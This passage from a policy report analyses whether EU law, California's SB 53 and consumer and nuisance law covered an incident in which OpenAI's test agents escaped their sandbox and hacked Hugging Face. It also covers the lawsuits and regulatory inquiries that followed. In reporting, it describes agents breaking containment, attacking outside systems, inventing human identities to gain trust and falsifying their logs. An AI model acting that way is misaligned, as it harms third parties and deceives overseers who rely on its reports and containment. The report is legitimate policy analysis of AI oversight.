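The harm-based rules fail on almost every question. Wider definitions would not help much, because these rules apply to what a company offers to people, and OpenAI was not offering the agents to anyone. The high-risk tier would have come too late anyway. The European Commission had prepared guidance on incident-reporting duties due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus then postponed them.

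The transparency article, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, looks more relevant to the British tests, in which an agent invented human identities to win a developer's trust. But the article covers systems that a provider intends to interact with people, and the testers did not intend the agent to do so. British tests are also outside the EU's rules.

The two frontier rules come closer to covering autonomous agents because they apply to a model however it is used. But it is uncertain whether either rule required OpenAI to report the attack.

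### Europe: whether the Act covers a test

The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the systemic-risk duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry disagrees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, he told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The Act does exempt research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

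An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. This view is narrower than the Commission's public one. If it is the Commission's policy, the Commission can act only after containment has failed, although the duty to reduce risks is supposed to prevent such failures.

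Scannell's argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under test. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that this model, unlike the other, was already available to the public, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the model had never reached the market. OpenAI could still reply that the version it tested had fewer safeguards and was not the one it sold.

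This dispute is good evidence that rules for present harms can obstruct rules for catastrophic risks, because lawyers can now cite an exemption carried over from product-safety law to argue against enforcing the frontier duties.

Whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends partly on the damage it caused. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If OpenAI had stopped the escaped agents before they reached Hugging Face, containment would have failed in much the same way, but there might have been no listed harm to report.

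The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company's first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and include any related near misses that the company's monitoring has found.

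### What European regulators did

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the office had found that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

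The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said they include questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office could therefore ask about escaping agents without a new law. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*), but a request for information is not a finding that the company broke the law.

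Formal reporting has been uneven. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report about a German wiki for software developers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Outside researchers had found that 3,103 agents made 14,666 edits there between May and July, using the site as a noticeboard. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

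Outsiders have few ways to prompt an investigation. The AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A separate channel for those duties is open only to companies that build products on someone else's model. A company attacked by OpenAI's agents could use neither unless it also built products on OpenAI's models. Employees and contractors, by contrast, can report a developer anonymously through a third tool.

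### California: a frontier law that required no report

California's SB 53 covers models before release, so OpenAI could not argue that the agents were only part of a test. But the attack was hard to fit within the law's definition of a critical safety incident. It had injured nobody, so only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack against each part of the deception category:

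- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. In July it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything or had simply used every means available to finish the task.
- The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the attack arguably met this condition.
- The incident must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

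They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". More than two weeks later, METR reported that agents had falsified their logs, which is much stronger evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had in July. The office could still have decided that the risk of catastrophe was too remote. In a later statement, it said only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", and Mission Local's account of the statement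 does not mention the new evidence.

The state also receives summaries of developers' own assessments of the risks from internal use. But Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum standards for these assessments, such rules can reward a company for assessing less, because it then has less to disclose.

SB 53 was written to address catastrophic risk, yet it does not cover an incident that many researchers regard as a warning of catastrophe. Laws about present harms therefore cannot be blamed for this failure. The main reason for it is SB 53's requirement of actual harm, which legislators in New York and later Illinois copied.

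Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though nobody can know whether the outside auditors it required would have found the weakness in time. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

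### Hacking, nuisance and consumer law

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign government had done the same to Hugging Face, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". But laws against hacking usually punish people who intend to gain access without permission. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and a court cannot convict a model. A nonprofit has still sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

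California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided the question of criminal intent by suing OpenAI on 16 November for creating a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs the public, and for breaking the state's law on unfair business practices. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public. The figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

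Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order could impose part of what SB 1047 would have required. The fines he seeks matter much less, since 80 violations at $2,500 each would cost each defendant $200,000, though a court might count violations differently.

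Florida used some of the same law in an earlier case about present harms. It sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, and its claims included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The groundwork claim predicts this kind of reuse. But public nuisance is much older than either case, and nothing in the reports on Bonta's lawsuit suggests that he needed Florida's example.

Other officials have used consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the attack as a problem with a released product, saying that OpenAI "released" the experimental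 model, although the attack happened during an internal test.

Someone harmed by an agent in Europe might seek compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that manufacturers can defend themselves by arguing that a product left their control against their will, a description that fits an escaped agent. Gori asks whether it should be enough for a developer to say it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

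### A released agent that hires or shops

Harm-based rules work better once a company sells an agent to do a particular job. Suppose an employer buys an agent that searches for candidates, ranks them and sends out rejections. The EU's high-risk duties will cover the agent when they take effect, because recruitment is a listed use. Colorado's new law will give a rejected applicant an explanation and a chance of human review, if the state can enforce it. Existing discrimination law applies to the employer whether a manager or an agent made the decision.

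The number of steps an agent takes still causes problems. An applicant may lose her chance before the agent ranks anyone because it never found her profile, and she cannot ask for an explanation of a decision she doesn't know about. An employer could also use a general-purpose agent to find and rank applicants. If courts extended Colorado's exemption for general-purpose chatbots to such agents, an employer that ignored the agent's terms of use could leave applicants without the law's protections.

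Purchases have less specific protection. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the law firm AWO. The analysis found significant legal gaps in all four scenarios it considered, including one in which an assistant manages a user's spending and investments badly.

A user who wanted her money back for something an AI assistant bought might have to prove that its developer failed to meet a standard of care that nobody has clearly defined. Under British data protection law, she would learn in general terms how the company used her data, but not why the assistant bought that product. Trusting the assistant too much might also weaken her claim, even though its makers designed it to win trust.

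Neither example would lead to an incident report. One unfair rejection or bad purchase falls far below the thresholds in SB 53, and it probably wouldn't trigger the EU's systemic-risk duties unless it were part of much wider harm. Regulators would have to learn about it from complaints, which is reasonable when the victim knows that something went wrong.

### Guidance and proposals for agents

Some governments have begun to write guidance specifically for agents. Singapore published a voluntary framework in January 2026 that advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can use, decide which actions need human approval, and make particular people accountable. In the United States, NIST asked for public advice on securing agents that same month and soon began work on agent standards, including ways to identify an agent and check what it is allowed to do.

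Four British regulators, including the competition and financial regulators, asked for evidence on how to verify that an agent has authority to act for its user, for example when it approves a payment. Their consultation closed on 14 August, according to Wright.

This work should help with released agents. For example, a shop that can check an agent's authority can refuse an order the customer never approved. The work would help much less with an agent that has escaped from a test, because such an agent has no user to represent and may ignore any permission system.

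European officials have mostly argued that they already have the powers they need. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the powers exist but told Soares that the AI Office needs more political support, money and technical staff to use them.

Researchers' proposals concentrate on reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025, so regulators have little experience with it. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that would change the government's understanding of the risks, even if nobody was hurt. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability,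 and security failures.

The proposal would give regulators power to update the list and to investigate, since existing state laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. To keep costs down, it would let companies send most reports at regular intervals and combine or anonymise some of them. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to decide whether the agents had "deceived" OpenAI.

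### Whether general duties are enough

Many lawyers would reply that legislators do not need special rules for each new kind of AI. Under the harm-centred approach described in Homeland Security News Wire, for example, a duty to protect people's safety would apply to both chatbots and agents. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* argues that the AI Act already has this flexibility, because it judges the most powerful models by their capabilities and other systems by their use. The article compares such a model to a jet engine, which can be dangerous before anyone knows what aircraft it will power.

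The response to the attack partly supports this view. Bonta did not need a law on agents to sue OpenAI, and the AI Office could question developers under an Act that lawmakers had finished two years earlier. A statute that defined agents by 2026 technology might soon be as outdated as the definitions in the chatbot laws.

But a general duty is useful only if someone finds out when it is violated. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI chose to announce its part. KQED points out that California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, but no comparable public disclosure law covers the developer whose agents did the hacking. If Bonta's figures are right, the public knew about only a third of OpenAI's incidents when he sued. In October, the EU's panel of independent scientific advisers raised the concern that many such incidents go unreported.
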